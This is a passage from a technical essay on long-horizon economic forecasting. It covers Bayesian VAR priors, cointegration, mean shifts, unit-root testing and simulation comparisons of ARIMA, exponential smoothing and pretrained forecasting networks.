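Another approach adjusts the model's forecasts without changing the fitted model. Tallman and Zaman (2020) do this in *Combining survey long-run forecasts and nowcasts with BVAR forecasts using relative entropy*. From the distributions whose mean matches the survey forecast, they choose the one closest to the model's own, as measured by relative entropy. This gives some simulated futures more weight than others. For example, if the model's ten-year forecast is normal with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation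 of 1.5, and the survey forecast is 2, a simulated path that ends at 2 gets 2.7 times the weight of one that ends at 3.5. The adjusted forecast has a mean of 2 but the same standard deviation, so matching the mean alone doesn't make the forecast look more certain, unlike the pseudo-observations in the pond study.

Researchers have also applied survey anchors to other economies and models. Ganics and Odendahl (2021) combine survey information with VAR forecasts for the euro area. Areosa and Gaglianone (2023), at Brazil's central bank, use state-space models to anchor long-term VAR forecasts to surveys.

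Berben, in *Priors for the long run*, asks whether anyone needs a VAR to forecast long-run inflation if the central bank can credibly achieve its target. For inflation alone, the target may well be enough. The inflation study described earlier, which fixed the mean at 2 percent, supports this. Output and investment have no comparable target, and the forecaster has to decide whether their levels revert at all.

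### A prior that favours unit roots

The sum-of-coefficients prior, which Doan and colleagues proposed in 1984, takes the opposite view from the steady-state prior. To see how it works, write the VAR in terms of changes:

$$\Delta y_t = c + \Pi\,y_{t-1} + (\text{terms in past changes}) + \varepsilon_t$$

The matrix Π measures how strongly the current levels affect the next changes. It equals the sum of the coefficient matrices at all lags, minus the identity matrix, and for an AR(1) it is φ − 1. The prior shrinks Π toward zero. If Π is exactly zero, no level tends to revert and every series has its own unit root.

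The forecaster can apply this prior by adding artificial rows to the data before fitting the model. For a single series, the extra row gives the current and previous values as $\bar y_0/\kappa$, where $\bar y_0$ is the average of the first few observations and κ controls the strength of the prior. The row has a zero where real rows have a 1 for the constant. For an AR(1), least squares then minimises

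$$\sum_{t}\,(y_t - c - \varphi y_{t-1})^2 + \left(\frac{\bar y_0}{\kappa}\right)^2(1-\varphi)^2$$

The last term penalizes values of φ away from 1, and the penalty is larger when κ is smaller. In the random-walk example, $\bar y_0$ is about 60. If the squared distances of the past values from their average add up to 6,000, setting κ = 1 raises the estimate of φ from 0.97 to 0.981.

The prior brings φ closer to its true value but makes the forecast worse. The artificial row has no effect on the constant, which becomes a drift term as φ approaches 1, so the forecast changes from a spurious curve to a straight line that is also spurious. Since the series climbed by an average of 0.8 a step, the forecast for the fortieth step rises from 107.7 to 114 with κ = 1 and to 132 with a very small κ.

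Putting 1/κ in the row's constant column changes the penalty to $\big((1-\varphi)\bar y_0 - c\big)^2/\kappa^2$, which is zero if the series is a random walk without drift or if its long-run mean equals its starting value. The row therefore penalises a long, predictable movement from the starting value to a distant mean, as well as drift when φ = 1. Sims and Zha used such a row in a multivariate prior. Giannone and colleagues found that adding it to the Minnesota and sum-of-coefficients priors had a negligible effect in their US models.

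### Cointegration

The sum-of-coefficients prior has another weakness when series are cointegrated, meaning that each has a unit root but some combination of them is stationary. In standard growth theory, technical progress permanently raises output, consumption and investment but leaves the ratios between them stable. Each series wanders, but if investment is unusually high relative to output, the ratio tends to return to its usual level. The prior weakens this correction because it pushes every series toward its own independent random walk.

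It seems natural that knowing about such a link would help most in the long run. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, show that on the usual measure of accuracy it doesn't. They use a simple pair of series:

$$x_t = m + x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

Here x is a random walk with drift m, and y is x plus temporary noise. A forecaster who sees both series predicts that each will be at $x_T + hm$ after h periods. If only y is observed, the forecaster has to estimate the current level of x from past values of y, which adds a fixed amount to the error variance. That amount is 0.62 if both kinds of shock have a variance of 1. The table shows how its share of the total error variance shrinks as the horizon grows.

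| Horizon | Error variance for y, using both series | Error variance for y, using only y | Total squared error for x and y, separate forecasts relative to joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.62 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 11 | 11.62 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 41 | 41.62 | 1.01 |

The current gap between the series helps predict the next few steps. By the fortieth step, almost all the error comes from future shocks to the random walk, which neither forecaster can predict.

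Earlier simulation studies found that imposing cointegration made long-horizon forecasts much more accurate. Christoffersen and Diebold argue that these studies compared a cointegrated model with a VAR that imposed no unit roots, so the gains came from imposing unit roots. In their own simulations, with samples of 100 observations, a VAR in differences, which ignores cointegration, did just as well as the cointegrated model at long horizons. The VAR without imposed unit roots did increasingly badly as the horizon lengthened, as we should expect, because short samples tend to exaggerate mean reversion.

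More recent evidence also suggests that the unit roots matter. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, examined forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead. Two very simple models appeared reasonably well calibrated, an AR(1) for series that are plausibly stationary and a random walk for those that are not.

Cointegration does matter to anyone who cares about the gap between the series. A finance ministry that forecasts tax revenue and spending may care more about the difference between them than about either level. In the example with x and y, the error variance for the gap y − x is 1 with joint forecasts and 1.62 with separate forecasts, at every horizon. Christoffersen and Diebold propose a measure that adds the squared error in the gap to the squared error in the step-to-step change in x. On this measure, the separate forecasts are 31 percent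 worse at every horizon.

### The prior for the long run

Giannone and colleagues wanted a prior that discourages reversion in the common trend but leaves room for it in the ratios. The forecaster first chooses a matrix H that turns the series into combinations. For the logs of output (Y), consumption (C) and investment (I), they use

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

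The first row gives the common trend, Y + C + I. The others give C − Y and I − Y, the logs of the ratios of consumption and investment to output. The model in changes then becomes

$$\Delta y_t = c + \Lambda\,(H y_{t-1}) + (\text{terms in past changes}) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \Lambda = \Pi H^{-1}$$

The loadings in each column of Λ measure how strongly one combination affects the next change in each series. For example, if investment's loading on I − Y is −0.03, an investment ratio 10 percent above normal lowers investment growth by about 0.3 percentage points in the next quarter.

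The prior centres every loading on zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\kappa_i\,\sigma}{|H_i\,\bar y_0|}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the shock to the series being predicted and $H_i\bar y_0$ is the starting value of combination i. Trending combinations usually have large starting values because they have been growing for a long time, so their loadings get a tight prior. Ratios usually have small starting values and get a looser one.

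A model of output and investment alone shows how this differs from the sum-of-coefficients prior. In the US data, log output and log investment start at about 5.5 and 4.0, so the trend starts at 9.5 and the log ratio at −1.5. The artificial rows below use κ = 1, and each has the same values for the current quarter and every lag, with a zero for the constant.

| Prior | Artificial row | Output | Investment |
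|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-coefficients | Output | 5.5 | 0 |
| Sum-of-coefficients | Investment | 0 | 4.0 |
| Long run | Common trend | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Long run | Ratio | 0.75 | −0.75 |

The common-trend row penalises any tendency of the two series to fall back together from a high level. The ratio row penalises any tendency of a gap between them to close, but it has only one-fortieth as much weight in the squared errors because its entries are smaller.

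Suppose shocks to investment have a standard deviation of 3 percent. A loading that closes 3 percent of the investment gap each quarter is 1.5 standard deviations from zero under the long-run prior, so modest evidence can support it. Under the sum-of-coefficients prior, the same loading is 6.5 standard deviations from zero.

The artificial rows work with ordinary software for fitting VARs, and forecasters can combine them with the Minnesota prior. A traditional cointegrated model is an extreme case that sets the trend loadings to exactly zero and places no prior on the ratio loadings. Setting all the loadings to zero gives a VAR in differences. Giannone and colleagues instead choose each κ partly from the data, starting from a prior centred on 1.

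### Forecast gains by series and horizon

To test the prior, Giannone and colleagues forecast US data from 1 to 40 quarters ahead and compared squared errors for 1985 to 2013. They re-estimated the models every quarter, using only earlier data.

| Model | Series | Result for the long-run prior |
|---|---|---|
| Three series | Investment and its ratio to output | Clearly more accurate than the Minnesota and sum-of-coefficients priors |
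| Three series | Output and consumption | More accurate than Minnesota, but close to sum-of-coefficients |
| Seven series | Inflation, interest rate and consumption | Largest gains over the other two priors |
| Seven series | Output, consumption and labour income | Less accurate than a VAR in differences |

With three series, the long-run prior's gains over the Minnesota prior became visible at horizons of two to three years and were large from five years. The long-run prior also did better than a traditional cointegrated model.

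The gain from returning the investment ratio to its mean can take a very long time to disappear, even though Christoffersen and Diebold's result seems to rule it out in the long run. Suppose the trend has quarterly shocks of 1 percent and the ratio varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 8 percent. After ten years, a forecast that keeps the ratio at its current value has an error variance of 40 + 2 × 64 = 168, compared with 40 + 64 = 104 for a forecast that returns it to its mean. The gain is 38 percent after ten years and still 12 percent after a hundred. Whether a link between series helps therefore depends on how large the swings in the gap between them are compared with the shocks that accumulate over the horizon.

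The seven-series results show how letting one trend influence another can make forecasts worse. In the late 1970s inflation was at a record high, and in earlier data high inflation had tended to precede weak output. All the VARs fitted to levels therefore forecast a severe and long-lasting fall in output, but the recession of the early 1980s ended fairly quickly. When Giannone and colleagues stopped the common trend in inflation and interest rates from affecting any series, the forecasts of output, consumption and labour income became almost as accurate as those from the VAR in differences, but the inflation forecasts got worse. Their prior has to shrink a combination's effect on all the series equally, so it can't remove the effect on output while keeping the effect on inflation.

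The test period also contains fewer than three separate decades, so the ten-year results depend heavily on a few episodes, such as the forecasts made in the late 1970s.

### Objections to the long-run prior

Amisano, of the Federal Reserve Board, discussed the paper at a European Central Bank workshop in 2016, and Berben, of the Dutch central bank, prepared a separate discussion. The 2017 version addresses several of the issues they raised.

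Amisano and Berben both asked what happens if theory is wrong about which combinations of series revert. In theory, the ratio of consumption to output should be stable, but in the US it has trended upward since 1980. Amisano suggested that this might explain why the new prior hardly improved the forecasts of output and consumption. Berben also cited evidence that investment goods have become relatively cheaper, so the quantity of investment tends to grow faster than the quantity of consumption even when spending on both grows at the same rate. The 2017 version avoids this problem by dividing all three series by the same price index, which makes the ratios depend only on spending.

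Giannone and colleagues argue that their prior should be more robust to a wrong ratio than a traditional cointegrated model, because the data can outweigh the prior, but they say this needs more work. They also tried a version that applies one joint row to all the ratios, so that the results don't depend on whether the forecaster picks, say, investment relative to output or investment relative to consumption. It generally did no better than the original, and sometimes worse. When they treated the consumption ratio as a trend instead, the errors fell below the original prior's for every series and horizon. But they made this change after seeing how the ratio behaved during the test period, and a forecaster in 1985 would have had much less evidence for it.

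Amisano pointed out that if a combination's mean is far from zero, its starting value is a poor guide to whether it reverts. In Villani's Swedish model, for example, the log of the real exchange rate has a prior mean of about 3.9, which depends on the scale of the price and exchange-rate indices. With the same κ, the long-run prior would therefore shrink its loadings more than twice as hard as those of the US investment ratio, even if both reverted at the same speed. Amisano proposed measuring persistence in earlier data instead. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely on the choice of κ to correct it.

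Amisano also asked whether it would be better to require some combinations to have exactly no effect, as traditional cointegrated models do. The three-series test offers some evidence against this, since the long-run prior forecast better than such a model. But that model had no other prior, so it may have forecast worse because it estimated too many coefficients freely.

Berben's main concern was that a forecaster using dozens of series may not have a theory about how they all move together. Giannone and colleagues suggest specifying only the combinations of series that the forecaster has a view on and putting no long-run prior on the rest. They concede that this may be a poor choice for large models, which need more prior information because they have many coefficients to estimate.

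## When a pull toward the mean helps and when it hurts

A pull can fail even when a series does revert, because the average that the forecaster chose may not be the value to which the series is returning. Let y be the last value, μ the true long-run value and m the value that the forecaster assumes. After h steps, the expected value of the series is μ + φ^h(y − μ). The pulled forecast is m + φ^h(y − m), and a flat forecast stays at y. Subtracting the expected value from each forecast gives its bias:

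$$\text{pull: } (1-\varphi^h)(m-\mu), \qquad \text{flat: } (1-\varphi^h)(y-\mu)$$

Both biases contain the factor 1 − φ^h, so if φ is right, neither the horizon nor the speed of reversion affects which forecast is better. The pull helps whenever m is closer to μ than y is. In the running example without its slope, y is 100 and m is 90, so the pull helps if μ is below 95.

With φ = 0.9, the pulled forecast for the twentieth step is 91.2. If μ is 92, that forecast has a bias of −1.8, compared with +7.0 for the flat forecast. If μ has moved to 103, the pull lowers the forecast while the series tends to rise, and the bias is −11.4, compared with −2.6 for the flat forecast.

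If a forecaster isn't sure whether the mean μ is still 90 or has moved to 103, the pull toward 90 has the lower expected squared error as long as the chance of a move is below 38 percent. The best value to assume for μ is the average of the two possible means, weighted by their probabilities, which is 93.9 if the chance of a move is 30 percent.

The speed of the pull matters too. If μ is 90 but the true φ is 0.99, the expected value at the twentieth step is 98.2. A forecast with φ = 0.9 is 7.0 too low, while the flat forecast is only 1.8 too high. At this horizon, a pull toward 90 is more accurate than the flat forecast only if the assumed φ is above 0.978. Once the horizon is longer than the true half-life (69 steps here), a pull of any strength toward the right mean is more accurate than the flat forecast.

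### A true random walk

If the series is a random walk, the flat forecast is unbiased, but a forecast pulled toward the mean is biased by (1 − φ^h)(m − y), which is −8.8 at the twentieth step in the example.

When the series is a random walk, the pull does more harm on average if the history is longer, because the series has had more time to wander from its past values. After T observations, the last value is typically about √(T/3) shock standard deviations from the past average. With φ = 0.9, the pull multiplies the mean squared error at the twentieth step by about 1.6 if there are 50 observations and by about 3.5 if there are 200.

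If a forecaster makes the opposite mistake and uses a flat forecast for a mean-reverting AR(1), the mean squared error, averaged over many origins, is 2/(1 + φ^h) times that of the correct forecast. This ratio rises with the horizon h but never exceeds 2. The flat forecast is therefore the safer choice when the history is long and there is real doubt about whether the series reverts.

A correct pull toward the mean also helps less when reversion is slow. With 50 observations and φ = 0.9, the past average is typically 1.3 away from the true mean, while the last value is 2.3 away. With φ = 0.99, these distances are 6.5 and 7.1, so the average predicts the long-run value only slightly better than the last value does.

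### When the long-run value moves

Economists call a lasting change in a long-run mean a location shift. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, treat such shifts as a normal part of economic forecasting and focus on limiting the damage to forecasts. They and their colleagues are especially concerned about equilibrium-correction models, which predict that a series will close part of its gap to a long-run value at each step. The AR(1) is the simplest example, and cointegrated models and most VARs fitted to levels are others.

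Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, shows why these models keep failing after a shift. Suppose a series with φ = 0.9 is at its mean of 90 when the mean moves to 103. Ten steps later, the series has climbed to 98.5, and its next value should be about 98.9. The model still assumes a mean of 90, so it forecasts a fall to 97.6. That forecast is 1.3 too low, as was the forecast at every earlier step, because each error equals (1 − φ) times the size of the shift. The model keeps making this error even after the series settles at 103.

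The errors in the predicted changes add up over longer horizons. At step h, the forecast of the level is too low by (1 − φ^h) × 13, which is 8.5 at the tenth step and 11.4 at the twentieth. But the predicted change from one step to the next becomes more accurate further ahead. By the twentieth step, it is off by less than 0.2, because both the series and the forecast have nearly stopped moving. A forecaster who checks only growth rates could therefore miss a large error in the level.

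Hendry considers shifts in the mean more damaging than shifts in the growth rate. If an economy's annual growth doubled from 2.5 to 5 percent, a forecast one quarter ahead would be off by only 0.4 shock standard deviations, while an equilibrium mean can easily move by 3 to 10. But over 40 quarters, the growth-rate error would add up to 16 standard deviations and keep growing, so both kinds of shift matter at long horizons.

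### Differencing and intercept correction

One remedy is to difference the model, which removes the mean from the equation. The differenced AR(1) predicts that each change will be φ times the previous one. Another is intercept correction, in which the forecaster adds the model's latest error to its constant for the whole forecast. For an AR(1) with known coefficients, both give a damped trend that starts from the last value, with the last change as its slope. Without noise, this forecast converges to the new mean using just two observations. If the series in the example moves from 90 to 91.3 and then to 92.47 after the shift, the last change is 1.17, and the forecast settles at 92.47 + 9 × 1.17 = 103.

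Noise makes this much less useful for long horizons. A shock of 1 in the last observation changes the forecast's long-run value by 1/(1 − φ), or 10. Averaging all the errors since the shift reduces the effect of noise, but the forecaster needs to know when the shift happened.

The table compares the remedies by their root mean squared error for a forecast 20 steps ahead, with φ = 0.9, a shock variance of 1 and a shift from 90 to 103.

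| Steps from the shift to the origin | Pull to the old mean | Flat forecast | Differenced, or corrected by the last error | Corrected by the average error since the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 14.6 | 11.6 (no errors yet) |
| 1 | 11.6 | 10.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

None of the methods helps if the series shifts just after the origin. After that, the pull to the old mean never improves, while the flat forecast improves as the series approaches its new mean. The last-error correction beats the flat forecast only for the first two steps. If there was no shift, the errors would be 2.3 for the pull, 3.0 for the flat forecast and 9.1 for the last-error correction. At this horizon, guarding against a shift with a flat forecast therefore adds fairly little error if no shift occurred, while a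 correction based on one error adds a great deal.

Correcting for a possible shift in the mean adds less error one step ahead than at longer horizons. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, show that differencing and intercept correction each double the variance of the one-step error. In their example, the mean of a series rises gradually by 1 in total, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1. Just after the rise begins, the mean squared error is 0.042 with either correction and 0.118 without. As a rough rule, correction reduces the one-step mean squared error if the shift is larger than a typical shock.

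Re-estimating the model doesn't solve the problem quickly, because the shift lowers the estimated speed of reversion. When Castle and colleagues re-estimated a model of British money demand after a large shift, the estimated share of the gap that closed each quarter fell from 10 to 5 percent. With enough new data, the estimated pull would disappear and the model would become a random walk with drift.

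The mean of an AR(1) process can shift because the constant changed or because φ, the coefficient on the previous value, did. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, find that when a change in φ causes the shift, detecting it does not correct the forecasts. Letting φ change at the same date can improve them markedly.

### British money after the 1984 Banking Act

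Hendry tests the remedies on quarterly data for M1, a measure of cash and money in current accounts, from 1963 to 1989. People tend to hold less of it when interest rates are high, because other assets then pay more. In 1984, a new law allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, which made holding money much cheaper. In a model that still used the market interest rate as the cost of holding money, the equilibrium was wrong by about half the money stock.

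The table shows errors in forecasts of real money growth, one quarter ahead, for the 20 quarters after the change.

| Forecast | Average error (%) | Root mean squared error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the old cost of holding money | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Same model, differenced | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Last quarter's growth | 0.0 | 2.25 |
| Average growth over the last four quarters | −0.07 | 1.8 |
| Model with the updated cost of holding money | 0.06 | 1.14 |
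| Same model, differenced | 0.05 | 1.79 |

The old model forecast a large fall in money during the largest sustained rise on record. A forecast that repeated last quarter's growth had less than half the error. Past data could not have revealed the problem, because current accounts paid no interest before 1984 and the old and updated models were identical until then.

The same data also support reversion. The updated model, which still pulls money toward an equilibrium, had an error 36 percent lower than that of its differenced version. So the pull was useful as long as the equilibrium was right, and the forecaster's main task was to notice that a change in the law had moved it.

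These results are for one-quarter forecasts, and the models used the same quarter's interest rate and inflation, which a real forecaster wouldn't have known. Castle and colleagues compare forecasts up to eight quarters ahead. They assume that people learned about the new accounts gradually and estimate the speed of learning from the data. Three quarters after the change, the estimates were still very unreliable. By the second quarter of 1985, they were good enough to reduce the root mean squared error by 55 percent. Intercept correction was even more accurate at first, but after three quarters the model with learning was better.

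This suggests using a mechanical correction straight after a shift and replacing it once there is enough data to model the change. However, the shift in British money demand is a single episode with a known date and cause. A forecaster who sees a pond's temperature stay above its average for a week has no such information to show whether the mean has shifted.

### Using a unit-root test to choose

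A forecaster without such knowledge can test for a unit root, usually with the Dickey-Fuller test, whose null hypothesis is that the series has one. If the test fails to reject that hypothesis, the forecaster differences the series. Otherwise, the forecaster fits a model that reverts to a mean or a trend line.

The test has low power, meaning that it often fails to reject a unit root when there isn't one. With φ = 0.97 and 100 observations, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.024, so the true value is only 1.2 standard errors below 1. But the version of the test with a trend rejects a unit root only if the estimate is at least about 3.45 standard errors below 1, because short samples exaggerate mean reversion.

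Diebold and Kilian examined whether such a weak test can still improve forecasts. They simulated series modeled on US output that either reverted to a trend line, with φ between 0.5 and 0.99, or followed a random walk with drift. The samples had 25 to 1,000 observations, and the forecasts ran up to 100 steps ahead. For each combination, they used 20,000 simulated series to compare always differencing, never differencing and following the test result.

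The unit-root test's low power is partly an advantage, because when φ is close to 1 and the sample is small, the correct model's estimates are biased and occasionally explosive, and a differenced model often forecasts better. In large samples these problems fade, and wrongly differencing a mean-reverting series doubles the mean squared error at long horizons, consistent with the limit of 2 derived above.

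Using the test to decide whether to difference worked at least as well as always differencing for almost every sample size and horizon, but sometimes did no better than never differencing. When φ was 0.9 or 0.97, the sample was moderate and the horizon was long, the test too often failed to detect mean reversion that the model could have used. The table summarises further simulations with settings typical of each data frequency.

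| Data | Observations | Horizon | Test gives better forecasts | Never differencing is as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 40–160 | 1–100 | φ ≥ 0.97; also φ = 0.9 with up to 70 observations | φ = 0.9 with longer samples |
| Quarterly | 80–200 | 1–16 | φ ≥ 0.97 | φ = 0.9 |
| Monthly | 240–480 | 1–48 | φ ≥ 0.99 | φ ≤ 0.97 |
| Daily | 360–720 | 1–90 | φ = 1; also φ = 0.99 with fewer than 600 observations | φ ≤ 0.97 |

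(For φ = 0.5, the two strategies were tied, because the test almost always rejects the unit root.)

Following this advice seems to require knowing φ before running the test. Diebold and Kilian reply that estimates of φ are usually above 0.97 for quarterly economic data and above 0.99 for monthly data, and that the true values are probably higher still. They therefore recommend the test for virtually all trending economic series.

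Their simulated series never undergo a location shift. A shift makes a reverting series look more like a random walk, so a forecaster who follows the test is more likely to difference the series. Differencing is often the better choice at long horizons after a shift, as the flat forecast's errors in the earlier table show. But the test can't distinguish a unit root from a mean that moved once, and if the mean moved, a pull toward the new mean would do better than either of the models being tested.

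### Testing forecasts at the horizon that matters

A more direct check is to choose an origin in the past, fit the model to the data up to that date, forecast h steps ahead and record the error. Repeating this from many origins shows how accurate the model would have been at that horizon.

The last value and the past average are useful baselines for this test because they represent no reversion and complete reversion. For an AR(1) with a known mean, the last value's mean squared error at horizon h is 2(1 − φ^h) times that of the mean, so the last value is the better forecast until the horizon reaches the half-life, and the mean is better after that. With φ = 0.9, the last value is better for the first six steps and the mean from the seventh onward. If the past average is not more accurate than the last value at any horizon in the test, there is little reason to pull the forecast toward it.

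However, long horizons leave few independent tests. Forty years of monthly origins provide 480 ten-year forecasts, but adjacent forecasts share 119 of their 120 future months. If the errors accumulate as in a random walk, the 480 squared errors contain about as much information as six independent ones, and the standard error of the estimated mean squared error is almost 60 percent of the estimate. Comparing two models on the same dates is more precise because many of the shocks affect both.

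Testing many series helps only if they don't share the same shocks. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition at up to three origins each, 18 months ahead. The windows for each series overlapped by six months, so they averaged the errors within each series and treated each series as one independent unit. They also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. These forecasts cover the same 18 months of one economy, so they provide much less independent evidence than the number of series suggests.

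Forecasters still need judgement when they use a significance test to choose a model. *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* (Costantini and Kunst, 2018) points out that adding such a test to a forecast comparison tends to favour the simpler model. With six effective observations, a forecaster who requires significant evidence before abandoning a random walk will almost always keep it, whether or not the series reverts.

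Average scores can also hide where a method does badly. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, compared 24 forecasting methods overall, by horizon and by type of series. The neural network with the best overall score beat the classical methods only when forecasting more than one step ahead. They also suggest averaging the errors over just the series on which a method does worst. This is a sensible check on a pull toward the mean, which may slightly improve forecasts for most series but make them much worse for the few whose mean has shifted.

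Prediction intervals need a separate test at the horizon of interest. With only six effective observations, the standard error of an 80 percent interval's measured coverage is 16 percentage points, so the test can detect only large errors, and passing it doesn't confirm that the intervals are right. Pooling results from different kinds of series can also hide errors in coverage. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, 80 percent intervals from one neural network contained 80 to 83 percent of actual values on average, but between 58 and 92 percent for individual combinations of process and history length.

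### Averaging a forecast with the past mean

A forecaster can average a model's forecast with the past mean. For an AR(1) with a known mean, the best weight on the last value at horizon h is φ^h, which gives the usual AR(1) forecast. An equal-weight average comes close to this over a range of horizons. It beats both the last value and the mean when φ^h is between 0.25 and 0.75, or from about 0.4 to 2 half-lives ahead. With φ = 0.9, this range runs from the third step to the thirteenth.

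A fixed weight reduces forecast drift but doesn't stop it. Averaging the local linear trend's forecasts in the running example with the past mean of 90 gives 115 at the twentieth step and 135 at the fortieth, so the forecast still rises by 1 a step. If the trend model's weight is 0.9^h instead, the average becomes

$$\hat y_{T+h|T} = 90 + 0.9^h\,(10 + 2h)$$

This gives forecasts of 100.8 at the first step, 100.5 at the tenth, 96.1 at the twentieth and 91.3 at the fortieth. The forecasts return gradually to the mean without any change to the model or the Kalman filter, and the forecaster can choose the weights by testing past forecasts at each horizon.

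Averaging also keeps the forecast's absolute error from exceeding the average of the separate absolute errors, as Ebrahim and colleagues note for combinations in general. But the error can still be much larger than the better forecast's. If the past mean is 40 too low and the model is exactly right, their equal average is 20 too low. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, an equal average of three classical methods had three times the best method's error in its worst case, because some of the three had failed badly.

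### Known processes with a break or a ceiling

Ebrahim and colleagues' October 2026 simulations allow a more controlled comparison, because the researchers knew which series reverted. They tested automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing procedures, as well as neural networks pretrained on large collections of other series, including Google's TimesFM-3. They began with forecasts over 12 steps.

The table shows results for a stationary AR(1) with φ = 0.7, a series with a unit root and a drift term, a level-break series, and a saturating series. In the level-break series, the level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise 70 percent of the way through the history. The saturating series followed an S-shaped growth curve that rose from 20 toward a ceiling of 200. Errors are relative to the average one-step error, over the history, of a forecast that repeats the previous value.

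| Process | Past values | Last value | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 24 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 1.42 |
| AR(1) | 200 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Unit root with drift term | 24 | 4.41 | 4.89 | 5.28 | 4.66 |
| Unit root with drift term | 200 | 4.51 | 4.28 | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| Level break | 24 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Level break | 200 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
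| Saturating growth | 24 | 5.42 | 1.27 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Saturating growth | 96 | 1.66 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.96 |
| Saturating growth | 200 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Because ARIMA can revert to the mean, its error on the AR(1) series was 22 percent lower than the last-value forecast's when the history was long, but only 10 percent lower when it was short. On the unit-root series with 24 observations, ARIMA's error was 20 percent higher than the last-value forecast's.

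All the methods in the table coped with the level break, since they give most weight to recent observations or can difference the data. A pull toward the average of the whole history would have failed, because that average is 14 units below the new level. Using it as the forecast would have produced about six times the error of the methods tested. The break did make the classical methods' 80 percent intervals too wide. The jump inflated their noise estimates, so the intervals contained 97 to 100 percent of the actual values and were about twice as wide as TimesFM-3's.

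The past average would have done even worse on the saturating series. With 96 past values, the average is about 80, while the series is above 185 and still rising. With 200 past values, growth ends before the forecast begins, and repeating the last value gave the lowest error in the table.

Ebrahim and colleagues then regenerated the series for 48-step forecasts. The table shows each method's worst result across the other eight processes, as a multiple of the best method's error, and its error on the saturating series with 200 past values.

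| Method | Worst case, steps 1–12 | Worst case, steps 13–24 | Worst case, steps 25–48 | Error on saturated series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.41 | 2.51 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.49 | 2.17 | 1.67 | 2.35 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 8.37 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon's pretrained network) | 2.94 | 2.71 | 3.33 | 5.30 |
| Last value, or last year's values for seasonal series | 1.66 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 1.11 |

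TimesFM-3 was the most dependable method for the first two years of monthly steps, but ARIMA was more dependable after that. Between the first 12 steps and the last 24, coverage of the 80 percent intervals fell from 79 to 76 percent for TimesFM-3 and from 76 to 72 percent for ARIMA.

On the saturated series, the networks wrongly forecast a decline. By the last step, TimesFM-3's average forecast had fallen to 128 and Chronos-2's to 146, while the series stayed near 200. The study couldn't establish why, but the forecasts look like a slow pull toward the series' past average of about 66. An AR(1) with that mean and a φ of about 0.98 would have ended at the same value as TimesFM-3's forecast. Over 48 steps, even such a weak pull produced more than seven times the error of repeating the last value.

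The same network made the opposite mistake on the real US economic series. Its average error was 12 percent higher than ARIMA's, partly because it predicted that a few recent movements, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, would continue much further than they did.

The simulations show how each method performs on a known process, but they are a poor guide to choosing a method for a particular series. Ebrahim and colleagues used results from the ten most similar simulated series to try to predict whether TimesFM-3 or ARIMA would do better on each real M4 series. The correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.06.
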